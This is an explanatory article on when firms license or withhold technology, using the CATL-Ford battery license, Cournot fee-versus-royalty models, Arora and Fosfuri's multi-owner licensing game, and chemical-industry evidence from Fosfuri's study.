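# Competitive threat and technology sharing: when firms license or transfer know-how and when they hold it back

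## What does it mean for a firm to share technology, and what does it risk?

A firm shares technology when it lets others use or learn a valuable technology it owns. It may sell a license, a contract that lets another firm use the technology, usually for a fixed fee, a royalty on each unit sold, or both. It may also put the technology into a company it owns with a partner, or publish it for anyone to use. Sharing can earn the owner money it could not make alone, but it can also help a competitor. Economists have long asked how competitive threat, meaning the profit or market share a firm expects to lose to a rival, affects the decision to share. The answer depends on who the rival is, since it may not be the firm that receives the technology.

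CATL, a Chinese maker of electric-car batteries, usually builds its own factories and sells the cells to carmakers. Under a 2023 agreement, it instead licenses to Ford its technology for making lithium iron phosphate cells, a cheap type that cuts the use of costly metals such as nickel and cobalt. Ford paid for the $3 billion cell plant in Marshall, Michigan, and owns and runs it. According to 虎嗅's *福特终于在美国造出电池，宁德时代却换了一种赚钱方式* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, CATL's engineers help set up the machines, train Ford's staff and raise output, but they are not allowed into the half of the building where Ford assembles the cells into packs. Finished cells pass through a dividing wall on a conveyor belt.

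Cell production began in October 2026. CATL now earns license and engineering fees in the United States without putting up the capital or bearing any losses if the plant runs badly, and it can sell the same process to other customers. The drawback for CATL is that Ford learns from the arrangement, and Ford already uses what it has learned at Marshall in an energy-storage business in Kentucky. Ford (2026) said "Ford is now in the battery business" when it announced the first shipment of cells.

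### How much control the owner keeps

CATL had several other ways to profit from its process in America, which differ mainly in how much control the owner keeps.

A firm keeps the most know-how to itself when it exports the finished product. A carmaker that buys a battery cell from CATL benefits from CATL's process without seeing it. Competitors can still learn something by buying the product and taking it apart, but how much they learn depends on the product. The US Office of Technology Assessment (1987) noted in *Technology Trade*, a study for Congress, that nobody can work out with certainty from a finished polymer how its maker produced it, and that each added step in the process makes this harder.

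With a wholly owned subsidiary, the firm builds or buys a plant abroad, keeps all of the shares, and sends its own methods there. The knowledge stays inside the firm, at least until employees leave for a competitor. A joint venture is a company that two or more independent firms own together. The partner's managers and engineers see the firm's methods in use every day, and the partner may have a competing business of its own.

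A firm that licenses its technology gives up running production altogether and relies on a contract. The contract can confine the licensee to certain countries, set quality standards and forbid resale. The owner can accept cash, shares in the licensee or another technology as payment. In the 1980s royalties ran from under 1 percent of sales in petroleum to 15 percent or more in pharmaceuticals. The risk is that a licensee can quietly use the technology in ways the contract forbids, and the Office of Technology Assessment called such agreements "notoriously difficult to police".

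The most open form of sharing is free release, in which the owner publishes the technology and gives up most of its control over who uses it. For example, a company might put an AI model's trained parameters online for anyone to download and run.

The order is only a rough guide. A license can teach the other side very little or nearly everything, and CATL's license, with its engineers on Ford's factory floor, probably transfers more than many joint ventures do. Still, most managers seem to prefer the forms that give them more control. The Office of Technology Assessment found that they seldom put licensing first when they have a choice. American companies made only 10 to 20 percent of their foreign license agreements with firms in which they held at least a tenth of the shares, but those agreements brought in about 70 percent of the revenue. Total licensing revenue was $5.8 billion in 1985,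 compared with American goods exports of $214 billion. At a typical royalty of 5 percent, it implies some $116 billion of foreign sales made with American technology.

### Why know-how is harder to sell than a patent

A patent gives its holder the right, for a limited time, to stop others from using an invention. In return, the holder must publish how the invention works. A license for a patent alone therefore transfers no knowledge. The licensee could already read the patent and is buying the owner's promise not to sue.

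Most license agreements cover more than patents, because a patent rarely contains everything a factory needs. They also cover know-how, the practical knowledge needed to make a technology work, much of it unwritten. For example, Ford could buy machines that make 40 battery cells a minute, but each cell takes about six and a half days from start to final inspection. Five of those days are an ageing test, during which staff watch the voltage for signs of hidden defects. A cell's cost depends on how much material the plant wastes, how often the line stops and what share of the cells pass, and a manufacturer learns to control these things mostly by running plants. Huxiu reports that Ford chose CATL because CATL had already built factories with hundreds of gigawatt-hours of capacity.

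People pass on tacit knowledge best in person. *International Technology Diffusion* (Keller, 2004), a survey of the research, cites the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who held that such knowledge can be passed on only by example, from master to apprentice. Bringing teacher and student together costs money.

Teece (1977), in *Technology transfer by multinational firms*, measured the cost of transferring manufacturing technology between countries. He defined it as the value of all the resources needed to get a technology from plants in one country working in plants in another. Keller reports that transfer took almost 20 percent of total project costs on average across Teece's cases, and 36 percent for machinery technology. Keller cites these figures to show that transfer is costly even when everyone involved wants it to succeed. United Nations University's *Towards a revised framework*, a chapter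 on technology transfer to developing countries, reports that Teece studied 26 projects and that the cost was higher for complex technologies, for recipients far behind the supplier, and for first transfers than for later ones.

The cost of transferring technology also gives the supplier a reason to teach less when the price is low. Sending copies of existing drawings costs little, but training people and adapting a process to a smaller market is expensive. When India's government limited what its firms could pay for foreign technology, European suppliers kept selling, but some included less in the package. One described the contents as "dies, drawings, specifications, not 'know how' let alone 'know why'". These suppliers had an interest in blaming the price, but the recipients' remarks also support their account, and some recipients admitted that they had underestimated how much there was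 to learn.

Teaching know-how is difficult, but the buyer first has to agree on a price. This is hard for any kind of information because, as Arrow (1962) showed in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, "its value for the purchaser is not known until he has the information". By then he has no need to pay for it, a problem known as Arrow's disclosure problem.

*NDAI Agreements* (2025) models the risk of disclosure formally. A seller has an invention whose value, ω, is between 0 and 1 and known only to the seller. The seller chooses how much to disclose, an amount ω̂ that cannot exceed ω. If the seller discloses nothing, the buyer does not invest and its payoff is 0. If the seller discloses something, the buyer can either pay a price P, which divides the value ω̂ between them, or take what it has seen without paying.

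Suppose the invention is worth 0.8 to the buyer and the seller reveals all of it. If nothing stops the buyer from taking it, the buyer gets 0.8 by taking it and 0.8 − P by paying a price P, so the buyer will refuse any positive price. If the seller reveals only 0.3 of the value, the buyer can steal no more than that, but the deal can't cover more than that either, and the remaining 0.5 goes unused.

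A patent eases the problem, because the owner can show the invention openly and sue anyone who uses it without paying. Arrow accepted that secure property rights would remove the paradox, but he doubted that the law could make them fully secure for something as intangible as information, since using knowledge productively reveals part of it and employees carry it from firm to firm. Secret know-how has even weaker protection. Buyers who cannot inspect it, he suggested, may go by the average past value of similar information. Sellers of unusually good know-how then get too little for it, which gives them another reason to keep it. Ford had some evidence to go on, because it could look at the factories that CATL had already built.

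### Using a technology and being able to make it

A firm can sell the use of a technology without giving the buyer the ability to make it. Keller makes this distinction for trade. A firm that imports an advanced component uses the foreign technology inside it, but the technology itself stays abroad. Diffusion is much deeper when local engineers master the technology well enough to do their own research with it.

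A scheme that Bell proposed in 1982, described by United Nations University, divides the transfer of technology into three stages: the knowledge needed to operate machinery, to solve production problems and expand a plant, and to change the technology itself. Recipients often stop at the first stage. A study of Tanzania's textile industry between 1960 and 1980 found only part of the operating knowledge and none of the other two kinds. In a sample of British transfers to Indian firms, suppliers said that 40 percent of the recipients had failed to absorb the know-how on offer. Some had no engineers to do so, and others were already making money and saw no reason to go further.

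Owners can also choose how much of their technology to share. The Office of Technology Assessment described how a communications company might license a foreign firm to make fiber-optic cable on condition that it import the connectors and amplifiers. The licensee would learn to make the cable, while the owner would keep the technology for the imported parts.

### Three sources of competitive threat

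A firm that shares technology risks turning the recipient into a rival, which is a reason to hold back or at least charge more. Between 1950 and 1980, Japanese firms signed more than 30,000 technology agreements with American companies and paid an estimated $10 billion for them, or roughly $330,000 per agreement. Japan's government barred most foreign investment and limited imports, so many American firms could earn money there only by licensing. They had already paid for the research, so almost any royalty looked like a gain, but they did not account for future competition. *Technology Trade* concludes that if managers had foreseen Japanese firms in the American market, they should have asked for more, and in the extreme might have refused. In economics, the revenue effect is what the owner gains in license payments, net of the deal's costs, and the rent dissipation effect is the profit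 it loses in its own market because the licensee competes there.

This danger is easy to overstate. Most suppliers in the developing-country studies did not think their recipients could take their markets, and for them the loss was mostly theoretical. A recipient that never learns to do more than operate the machines remains a customer for a long time.

Other owners of the same or a similar technology pose a different threat, which encourages a firm to share. If another supplier is willing to license, refusing sends the fee to that supplier without keeping the recipient out of the market. This also qualifies the Japanese case, since American help rarely went beyond what Japanese firms could get from Europe. In India, Soviet and Eastern European suppliers weakened the hold of the big international steel, drug and electrical companies, and more competition among suppliers generally made them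 more willing to transfer core skills for adequate payment.

The risk that a recipient will invent the technology for itself also favors sharing, if the recipient is capable of it, because an owner that refuses may face the same competitor without earning royalties. Japanese firms refused to license video-cassette recorder technology to South Korean companies, and the Koreans developed their own. When American chipmakers stopped licensing their microprocessor designs to Japanese firms, the refusal helped bring about an agreement between Fujitsu and Hitachi to design a family of processors together. These refusals were not necessarily mistakes. Independent development takes time, and a few years without a rival may be worth more than the royalties, particularly since a license lets a capable recipient catch up sooner.

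All three threats can affect a single deal, as they do CATL's with Ford. Ford talked to several battery makers around the world before choosing CATL, so CATL could not assume that refusing would leave Ford without cells. Ford is also developing its own lithium- and manganese-rich battery chemistry. And its staff at Marshall learn more each month about making the cells that CATL would otherwise have sold to Ford.

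## When does a firm with the better technology license a competitor?

The threat from the recipient is the simplest of the three to analyze. Suppose one firm owns a technology, no other supplier has anything similar, and the firm asking for a license can't invent a substitute. If the owner can make and sell the product itself, it has to weigh the revenue effect of a license against the rent dissipation effect.

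Economists usually make this comparison with the Cournot model, in which each firm decides how much to produce, taking the other firms' output as given, and the price settles where buyers take everything produced. In the simplest version, production costs nothing and the price is P = 1 − Q, where Q is total output. If the other firms make R units in total, a firm that makes q units earns q(1 − R − q), which is highest at q = (1 − R)/2. When N identical firms all choose this way, each makes 1/(N+1) units, the price is also 1/(N+1), and each firm earns 1/(N+1)².

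A monopolist in this market earns 1/4, or 0.250. If it licenses one competitor, each firm earns 1/9, or 0.111. The licensee had no business before, so it would pay up to its whole profit for the license. Even then, the owner would end up with only 0.222. It would lose 0.028 on the deal, so it refuses. A second licensee would make the loss larger, since three firms together earn only 0.188. A more elaborate contract wouldn't help either, because 0.250 is the most that anyone can earn in this market and the owner already earns it.

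### When the competitor is already in the market

A firm that asks for a license often already makes the product with an older, more expensive process. The owner of the better technology would therefore still face a competitor after refusing, which changes the result.

Suppose the price is 32 − Q, where Q is the two firms' total output, and the old process costs 20 per unit. The difference, A = 32 − 20 = 12, measures the size of the market. The owner has a new process that saves e per unit. Without a license, the owner makes (A + 2e)/3 units and the competitor makes (A − e)/3. If the competitor licenses the process for a fixed fee, both firms have the lower cost and each makes (A + e)/3. Either way, each firm's profit before any fee is the square of its output.

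The fee only moves money from one firm to the other, so a deal is possible only if the license does not reduce their joint profit. Fauli-Oller and Sandonís (2022) set out the reasoning in *Fee versus royalty licensing in a Cournot duopoly with increasing marginal costs*. The licensee will pay at most the increase in its profit, and the owner will accept if that covers its own loss. The license changes joint profit by e(2A − 3e)/9, which is positive only if the saving e is below 2A/3. With A = 12, joint profit rises only if the saving is below 8.

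When the saving is 3, the owner earns 36 without a license and the competitor earns 9, for a total of 45. With a license, each earns 25 from its sales, for a total of 50. The owner can charge a fee of up to 16, which more than covers the 11 it loses on its own sales, so it licenses the process. When the saving is 9, the owner earns 100 without a license and the competitor earns 1. With a license, each would earn 49 from its sales, and the total would fall from 101 to 98. The competitor would pay at most 48, which is less than the 51 the owner would lose on its own sales, so the owner keeps the process to itself.

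A license has two opposite effects on joint profit. It replaces the competitor's expensive production with cheaper production, which *Licensing in the Theory of Innovation* (Gallini and Winter, 1985) identifies as the source of gain once an invention exists. It also makes the competitor produce more, which lowers the price for both firms. The cost saving is 9 in both examples, since the competitor saves 3 on each of 3 units in the first and 9 on a single unit in the second. The extra competition costs the two firms 4 in the first example and 12 in the second. The loss is larger in the second because the large advantage has already pushed the competitor almost out of the market, and a license would bring it back in.

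Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *On the Licensing of Innovations*, reached this conclusion in a model of two firms that first compete to develop an innovation and can then license it for a fixed fee. Equally efficient firms tend to license minor innovations, and they do not license major ones. The extreme case is a "drastic" innovation, which lets its owner charge the full monopoly price and still undercut everyone who uses the old process. In the example, the innovation becomes drastic at a cost saving of 12. The owner's cost is then 8, its monopoly price is 20, and the competitor can't sell at a profit. The owner is in the same position as the monopolist who earns 0.250.

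The examples assume that the owner makes a final offer and keeps the whole gain. A licensee that bargains well keeps some of the gain, but the dividing line stays at 2A/3 because it depends only on whether there is a gain to divide. But the division matters for research. Katz and Shapiro found that the possibility of licensing can even reduce the returns to innovation if the licensee captures most of the benefit.

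### Charging by the unit

The owner can avoid most of the extra competition by charging a royalty on each unit instead of a fixed fee. In the case where the saving is 9 and the owner refused to license, a royalty of 9 means each unit still costs the competitor 20, made up of 11 to produce it and 9 in royalty. The competitor therefore still makes 1 unit, and the price stays at 21. The owner still earns 100 on its own sales and collects 9 in royalties, for a total of 109.

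| | Price | Owner earns | Competitor earns | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saving of 3, no license | 23 | 36 | 9 | 45 |
| Saving of 3, fixed fee of 16 | 22 | 41 | 9 | 50 |
| Saving of 3, royalty of 3 per unit | 23 | 45 | 9 | 54 |
| Saving of 9, no license | 21 | 100 | 1 | 101 |
| Saving of 9, fixed fee of 48 | 18 | 97 | 1 | 98 |
| Saving of 9, royalty of 9 per unit | 21 | 109 | 1 | 110 |

Wang (1998), in *Fee versus royalty licensing in a Cournot duopoly model*, explained that a royalty has the advantage because it lets the owner keep its cost advantage over the licensee, which the owner gives up under a fixed fee. The owner also earns more from a royalty when the saving is 3, making 45 compared with 41 from a fee. For every innovation that is not drastic, licensing for a royalty is more profitable than refusing to license, since the owner's own sales do not suffer and it collects royalties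 as well.

The royalty leaves the price to buyers at 21. A fixed-fee license would lower it to 18, if the owner were willing to grant one.

The advantage of the royalty depends on the owner having sales to protect. *Fees versus royalties and the private value of a patent* (Kamien and Tauman, 1986) studies an inventor who produces nothing and licenses a whole industry. This inventor faces no rent dissipation and earns more from a fixed fee, because a royalty discourages the licensees from producing.

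In practice, most licenses include a royalty. In a 1984 survey of American firms by Rostoker, 39 percent of licenses used a royalty alone, 46 percent a royalty with a fee, and 13 percent a fee alone. Only three of the 7,204 patent licenses between 1976 and 2022 studied in *The Economics of Patent Licensing* (Chemmanur, Chen and Zhang, 2024) used a fixed fee alone. That sample came mainly from companies' filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. This fits Wang's result but is weak evidence for it, since firms also charge royalties to licensees that are not competitors. A royalty is attractive to any buyer who can't judge a technology in advance, because the buyer pays little if the technology turns out to be useless.

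### What can defeat the royalty

Competitors license each other less often than the model's results for royalties suggest. Hsu and Wang, in *On the Licensing of Innovations under Strategic Delegation*, say economists widely recognize that such licenses are uncommon. One reason they give is Arrow's disclosure problem. Another is that an owner may not want to reveal information that bears on its other research.

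They also point out that the owner may be unable to see how much the licensee produces, or whether it has passed the technology on to someone else. This gives the licensee a strong incentive to cheat. In the example with a saving of 9, it earns 1 on a unit that it reports and 10 on a unit that it hides. If it could hide everything, it would produce as if the license were free, and the owner would earn 49 instead of the 100 it earned before licensing. Some specialized engineering firms in the chemical industry prefer a lump sum because they are unwilling or unable to follow how a plant performs once it is running, according to de Bettignies, Gainullin and colleagues (2018), in *The Effects of Downstream Competition on Upstream Innovation and Licensing*.

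The possibility of inventing around the patent also limits the royalty, because a licensee will never pay more per unit than the technology saves it compared with its best alternative. So far that alternative has been the old process. If the competitor could cheaply develop its own process that saved 6 per unit, it would refuse any royalty above 3. The owner would still prefer licensing to refusal, but it would earn 79 instead of 109, because it would face a stronger competitor whether or not it licensed. A royalty that takes the whole saving also gives the licensee a strong reason to look for such a process.

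Competition law is a further obstacle, because a firm can use a license to pay a competitor to leave the market. The royalty in the example only keeps the price where it was, but the same kind of contract could raise it. Suppose the saving is 3 and the firms agree on a royalty of 7.50, with the owner paying the competitor a lump sum to accept it. The competitor would then produce nothing, and the price would rise from 23 to 24.50, the monopoly price.

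Authorities therefore treat licenses between competitors more strictly than other licenses. Under the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2026/877* (2026), which replaced a 2014 version this spring, a license between competitors is automatically exempt from the European Union's ban on anticompetitive agreements only if their combined market share is at most 20 percent. Firms that do not compete with each other may each have up to 30 percent. An agreement that fixes the prices charged to others loses the exemption whatever the firms' shares. A license above the limits may still be legal, but the parties have to be ready to defend it on its merits. The two firms in the example would have to do so, because together they hold the whole market.

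### Owners that can't serve the whole market

The owner in these examples can produce any amount at the same unit cost. Many inventors are small firms without the factories to do that, which makes sharing more attractive to them. Colombo, Filippini and Sen (2020), in *Licensing with capacity constraint*, studied an owner that competes with its licensee but can produce only a limited amount. When the limit is tight, the owner licenses even an innovation it would otherwise have kept, and prefers a fixed fee to a royalty.

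Suppose the owner with a saving of 9 can make only 4 units. Without a license, it earns 52, and the competitor, still using the old process, also makes 4 units and earns 16. With a fixed-fee license, the competitor makes 8.5 units and earns 72.25 before the fee, so the owner can charge 56.25. The price drops to 19.50, but the owner sells only 4 units at that lower price, and its total income is 90.25. With a royalty of 9 instead, it would earn 88. The best contract combines a royalty of 4 with a fee and earns the owner 94.25.

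Costs that rise with output have a similar effect. If each extra unit costs more to make than the last, two firms can produce a given amount more cheaply than one. Fauli-Oller and Sandonís found that when costs rise steeply enough, licensing for a fixed fee is profitable for an innovation of any size, including a drastic one. The monopolist's refusal to license in the simplest model therefore depends on its unit costs not rising as it expands.

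Distance, trade barriers or lack of expertise may also keep an owner out of part of the market. It can then license the technology for only the places or uses it can't reach. Suppose that the monopolist earning 0.250 at home can't sell in a second country of the same size. If the license covers only that country, the licensee earns 0.250 there, and the owner can charge up to that amount without losing anything at home. If nothing stops the licensee from also selling in the owner's country, the licensee earns 0.361 in total and the owner's home profit falls to 0.111. An owner who foresees this charges 0.361 and ends up with 0.472, well above the 0.250 it would earn without licensing.

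An owner who doesn't foresee that the licensee will compete in its home market charges 0.250 and ends up with 0.361, still more than it would have earned by refusing. But if the second country is worth only a quarter as much, the fee is about 0.063 and the owner ends up with 0.174, less than it had before. For the American firms that licensed to Japan, the model implies that refusing would have been better only where Japan's market was worth little compared with the sales at risk at home.

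A firm can also license a competitor but limit how it uses the technology. A battery maker, for example, might license its process only for stationary storage and keep the car market for itself. Such limits are easier to enforce for patents than for know-how, because a court can tell which products use a patented process but can hardly stop engineers from applying what they have learned.

### Why licenses go to customers more than to rivals

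If the rent dissipation effect matters in practice, owners should prefer to license firms that don't compete with them rather than rivals. Customers are especially good candidates, because a customer with better technology may buy more of what the owner sells.

Chemmanur and colleagues tested this on their sample of licenses. They compared each actual pair of licensor and licensee with up to 35 hypothetical pairs that could have made a deal but didn't, which they constructed by substituting firms of similar size in the same industries. A license was more likely when the licensee was downstream of the licensor, meaning the kind of firm that buys or distributes the licensor's products. It was less likely when the two firms held patents in similar fields, which the researchers took as a sign of potential rivalry.

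The second result could have another explanation. Two firms can hold similar patents without selling to the same customers, and a firm with similar patents may have less need of a license. But the study also found that licensees choosing among a licensor's patents pick the ones closest to their own. This suggests that similarity makes a technology more useful to the buyer, and that the reluctance comes at least partly from the owner. Licensing was also more common in concentrated industries than in competitive ones, and the researchers suggest that owners in competitive industries hold on to their patents to protect their lead. The sample covers deals that were between public companies and large enough to disclose, so it may not describe small private licensors.

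Licensing technology to a customer raises the owner's sales only if the customer still has to buy something from the owner afterward. A customer is therefore not always a safe licensee, as CATL's license to Ford shows.

### One licensee or all of them

An owner that decides to license must also decide how many firms to license. The relevant competition here is among the buyers of the license. De Bettignies and colleagues studied an inventor that produces nothing itself and can license a cost-saving innovation to one or both of two competing firms. In their model, the inventor charges fixed fees because courts can't verify the firms' output.

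When only one firm gets a license, its costs fall below its competitor's, and it uses this advantage to win customers. The license is worth more if the products are close substitutes, because customers then switch easily. When both firms get the license, neither gains an advantage, and both earn the same as if the innovation did not exist. Each pays only to avoid falling behind. Tougher competition makes a license that both firms hold less valuable, because a firm's margins are thin whether it has the license or not.

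In the model, the inventor earns 1/(18 − 2θ) from licensing one firm and 2/(9 + 2θ) − h from licensing both, after the cost of research. Here θ, which runs from 0 to 4.5, measures how similar the products are, and h is the extra cost of negotiating a second license. If h is 0.05 and θ is 1, licensing both firms earns 0.132 and licensing one earns 0.063. With the same h and θ at 4, licensing both earns 0.068 and licensing one earns 0.100. The inventor switches from licensing both firms to licensing one at θ = 3.

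This result depends on the extra cost h, because if a second license cost nothing to negotiate, licensing both firms would be better at every level of competition in the model. Tougher competition narrows that advantage until the negotiating cost makes a single license the better choice. The inventor must also be able to promise that it won't sell a second license later, since the first buyer will otherwise pay less. An exclusive license puts that promise in a contract. Under European law, it also bars the owner from producing with the technology in the area or use that the license covers.

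The researchers checked the prediction against 605 observations of American licensing deals from 1990 to 2006. Inventors whose customers' industries were more competitive were more likely to grant exclusive licenses, even after the researchers controlled for the licensor's size, earlier licenses and industry. This result is a correlation. The researchers used sudden cuts in import tariffs to isolate the effect of competition on inventors' patenting, but not on their choice between one licensee and several.

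An owner may also license only some buyers, even with a royalty, if the buyers differ, as Sandrini (2023) showed in *Price vs Market Share with Royalty Licensing*. A firm with high costs gains more from a new process and will pay a higher royalty, but a low royalty attracts every firm and covers more sales. Suppose the market price is again 32 − Q, one firm has a cost of 14, the other has a cost of 20, and an outside inventor has a process that costs 13. To license both firms, the inventor must keep the royalty at 1, and it earns 12. It earns 16.67 if it licenses only the high-cost firm at a royalty of 5. If the process costs 11 instead, the inventor earns 36 by charging both firms a royalty of 3, against 24 from the high-cost firm alone, so it licenses both.

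## Why do firms license when rivals own similar technology?

The owners discussed so far each had a technology that nobody else could supply, but in many industries several firms have developed their own processes for making the same product. Fosfuri (2006) reported in *The Licensing Dilemma* that about 25 processes were available for making the plastic polyethylene, and that big producers such as Dow, BP and Union Carbide competed to license theirs. De Bettignies and colleagues cite an estimate that chemical firms obtain 79 percent of the technology they use through licenses.

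These licensors have factories and customers of their own, so a model with a single owner of the technology implies that they should often refuse to license. Arora and Fosfuri (1999) explained why such firms license anyway in *Licensing the Market for Technology*, a working paper that a journal published in 2003. A new competitor takes profit from every firm in the market, but only the owner that licensed the technology to it collects the fee.

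### A game with two owners

Take the simplest market again, where production costs nothing and the price is 1 − Q. Two firms each own a process for making the product, and many other firms could make it only with a license. Suppose each owner can license at most one of these newcomers, for a fixed fee equal to the newcomer's whole profit.

If neither owner licenses, two firms produce and each earns 0.111. If only the first owner licenses, three firms produce and each earns 0.0625 from its sales. The first owner loses 0.049 on its own sales but collects a fee of 0.0625, so it ends up with 0.125. The second owner also loses 0.049 but collects no fee.

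| | Second owner refuses | Second owner licenses |
|---|---|---|
| First owner refuses | Each earns 0.111 | First earns 0.0625, second earns 0.125 |
| First owner licenses | First earns 0.125, second earns 0.0625 | Each earns 0.080 |

The two owners face a prisoner's dilemma. Each earns more by licensing, whether the other refuses (0.125 against 0.111) or licenses (0.080 against 0.0625), so both license. Four firms then produce, the price drops from 0.333 to 0.200, and each owner earns 0.080 instead of the 0.111 it would have earned if both had refused.

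With N producers, a firm that grants one license gains 2π(N+1) − π(N), where π(N) is the profit each of N firms earns. A monopolist would lose 0.028, as before. The gain is 0.014 with two producers, 0.018 with three and 0.016 with four, and it keeps shrinking to 0.006 with ten.

Arora and Fosfuri showed that a technology owner can gain from licensing even when its competitors have no technology to license, because the owner and its licensee together take a larger share of the market at the others' expense. The owner has a further reason to license if a second owner also licenses.

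A royalty helps an owner less when another firm owns similar technology than when the licensee is its only competitor. Suppose the first owner charges its licensee 0.2 per unit as well as a fee, and the second owner refuses to license. The licensee produces less, so the price is 0.300 instead of the 0.250 it would be with a fee alone. But the second owner also benefits from the higher price, and the first owner's total income falls from 0.125 to 0.120. The first owner wants its licensee to sell a lot, because many of those sales are taken from the second owner.

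Fosfuri points out that the threat from other technology suppliers can lead even a monopolist to license. Suppose an engineering firm that makes nothing itself owns a process as good as the monopolist's. If the monopolist refuses to license a newcomer, the engineering firm will license the newcomer instead, and the monopolist's profit will fall from 0.250 to 0.111 anyway. If the monopolist grants the license, it will earn the same 0.111 plus a fee. The fee may be small, because the newcomer can seek competing offers from the two sellers. The argument also depends on the two processes being about equally good, and an owner with a clearly better process may still prefer to refuse.

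### Why low contracting costs can hurt the owners

The limit of one license each is artificial. Without it, if products were identical and deals cost nothing to make, each owner would always want one more firm using its process than the other owner has, so both would keep adding licenses and the price would keep falling.

In practice, writing a contract and teaching the licensee cost money, which ends the race. Arora and Fosfuri include a fixed cost for each license. With the limit removed, the two owners' behavior varies with this cost as follows.

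| Cost of each license | Licenses per owner | Price | Each owner earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.020 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.111 |
| 0.010 | 1 | 0.200 | 0.070 |
| 0.003 | 2 | 0.143 | 0.055 |

When two firms own similar technologies, lower contracting costs lead to more licensing and reduce both firms' profits. Each firm saves on its own contracts but loses more from the additional licenses the other grants. A single owner with ordinary competitors would always gain from lower contracting costs. Arora and Fosfuri conclude that stronger patents, which make licenses easier to write and enforce, may reduce profits and even discourage research in an industry with several owners.

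At a cost of 0.015, the outcome depends on what each owner expects the other to do. If neither licenses, each earns 0.111 and would earn 0.110 by licensing alone. If both license, each earns 0.065 and would earn 0.0625 by stopping. Owners in one industry could therefore license while those in another refuse, even if both industries have the same costs and number of owners.

Buyers gain from the lower price, but the deals can still waste money. If there are four owners and each license costs 0.010 to arrange, three of them will license, although even the first license adds only 0.006 to the combined benefit of buyers and firms. The owners license anyway because of the fee, most of which is profit taken from the other producers.

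### Similar products and owners without factories

In these examples, the owner gains from a license because the other firms bear much of the loss. They bear less of it if buyers can easily tell the products apart. Arora and Fosfuri assume that a licensee makes the same variety of the product as its licensor, so it competes most directly with that firm.

Let μ measure how similar the two owners' products are, from 0 for unrelated products to 1 for identical ones. An extra unit of one product lowers the other's price by μ times as much as it lowers its own. At μ = 0.5, each owner earns 0.160 if neither licenses. If one owner grants a license, its earnings from its own sales fall to 0.074, while the other owner's earnings fall only to 0.132. A fee equal to the licensor's own sales earnings would bring its total to 0.149, still below 0.160, so it refuses to license. With no contracting cost,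 a first license is profitable only if μ is above about 0.77.

Arora and Fosfuri found this pattern in the chemical industry. Producers licensed widely in air separation, pulp and paper, and petrochemicals, where competing products are much alike, but licensed little in pharmaceuticals and organic chemicals, where products differ.

A technology owner that doesn't make the product has no sales to lose, so it will license even to firms that would compete with a monopolist. This can lead the monopolist to license too. Suppose a research laboratory develops a process as good as the monopolist's, and granting each license costs 0.010. If the monopolist refuses to license, the laboratory does best by licensing two newcomers. The monopolist's profit then falls from 0.250 to 0.0625, but it can raise that to 0.070 by licensing a newcomer of its own. Without the laboratory, the monopolist would not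 license. Arora and Fosfuri similarly proved that in an industry with two technology owners, replacing one producer with a laboratory makes the remaining producer license more.

### Ethylene glycol and acrylic acid

Union Carbide began making ethylene glycol, the main ingredient of many antifreezes, commercially in the 1920s. It became the world's largest producer and for decades kept its process to itself. By the end of the 1940s, Shell and an engineering firm called Scientific Design had developed their own processes. Scientific Design didn't sell ethylene glycol and licensed its process to almost anyone who would pay. That process now has the largest share of the world's built capacity. Shell both used and licensed its own process, and Union Carbide eventually started licensing too, though selectively. According to Fosfuri, Shell and Union Carbide might have guarded their market shares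 more carefully if Scientific Design had not been licensing. The market now has many producers and strong competition in most regions.

Firms have become less willing to license technology for making acrylic acid, an ingredient of paints, adhesives and detergents. The Japanese firm Nippon Shokubai developed the standard process in the 1970s and licensed it until the mid-1980s. Mitsubishi Chemicals also supplied the process, while the German firm BASF refused to license its own technology. Today every potential licensor also makes acrylic acid, and all have similar stakes in the market. They license mostly to reach growing markets that they couldn't otherwise enter. Fosfuri suspects tacit collusion, in which each firm limits its licensing because it expects the others to do the same.

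Acrylic acid had more than one source of technology in both periods. It differed from ethylene glycol in who owned the technology, because ethylene glycol had an owner with nothing to lose by licensing. When all the owners are producers that compete in the same market year after year, they have both the motive and the opportunity to escape the prisoner's dilemma. Before the Second World War, Europe's leading chemical firms did so openly by forming cartels and strictly controlling licensing to keep prices up.

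BP licensed its polyethylene technology aggressively in a market where its share was small and other sources of technology were plentiful. In acetic acid, where it had a strong process and a large market share, it usually licensed only to get into markets it couldn't reach otherwise. Shell licensed its ethylene glycol process but refused to license its epoxy and polyketone technology because "it would threaten our market", a spokesperson said.

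Critics of Union Carbide argued that licensing its Unipol process for plastics so widely had reduced both the industry's profits and its own. The model allows for both losses, but it also implies that Union Carbide would have done worse if it had refused to license while the others licensed.

### Fosfuri's test on 153 chemical firms

Fosfuri tested these ideas with a commercial database of more than 36,000 chemical plants worldwide, which recorded who had licensed the technology for each plant. The sample covered 153 firms from North America, Western Europe and Japan with sales above $1 billion, and 107 products, most of them bulk chemicals. Fosfuri divided the world into seven regions because many bulk chemicals are expensive to ship and firms tend to make them near their customers.

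Fosfuri counted a firm as a potential supplier of a process if, between 1980 and 1985, it had licensed the technology or built a plant using its own technology. Fosfuri then counted the plants that each of these firms licensed between 1986 and 1996. The sample had 1,748 combinations of firm, product and region, with an average of only about one licensed plant for every three combinations. The average firm faced three rival suppliers.

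Licensing rose with the number of rival suppliers up to about six, and then fell. With everything else at its average, a firm with five rivals licensed about 50 percent more than a firm with none. By the same estimate, a firm with about 12 rivals licensed only as much as a firm with none. Fosfuri attributes the decline to the limited number of possible licensees and to competition among sellers, which drives fees down until they no longer cover the cost of the deal.

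The simple model gives the same pattern. If each license costs 0.015, a first license is profitable when the market has three or four producers, but not when it has two or five.

A firm's own market share had the opposite effect, as the BP example suggests. Fosfuri says that raising a firm's share from 5 to 10 percent cuts its licensing by about 40 percent, but the paper's printed coefficient, −6.506, implies a fall of 28 percent. This kind of regression multiplies the licensing rate by e raised to the coefficient times the change in share, and e to the power of −6.506 × 0.05 is 0.72. A fall of about 40 percent would match a rise of 8.5 points, one standard deviation of market share in the sample, so Fosfuri may have mixed up the two changes.

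The effect of product differences has a similar problem. Fosfuri couldn't directly measure how much the output of different processes varies, so the paper combines three rough indicators into an index, including the number of different raw materials that firms use to make the product. The paper reports that a one-standard-deviation rise in this index cuts licensing by 40 percent, but the printed coefficient and standard deviation imply 56 percent.

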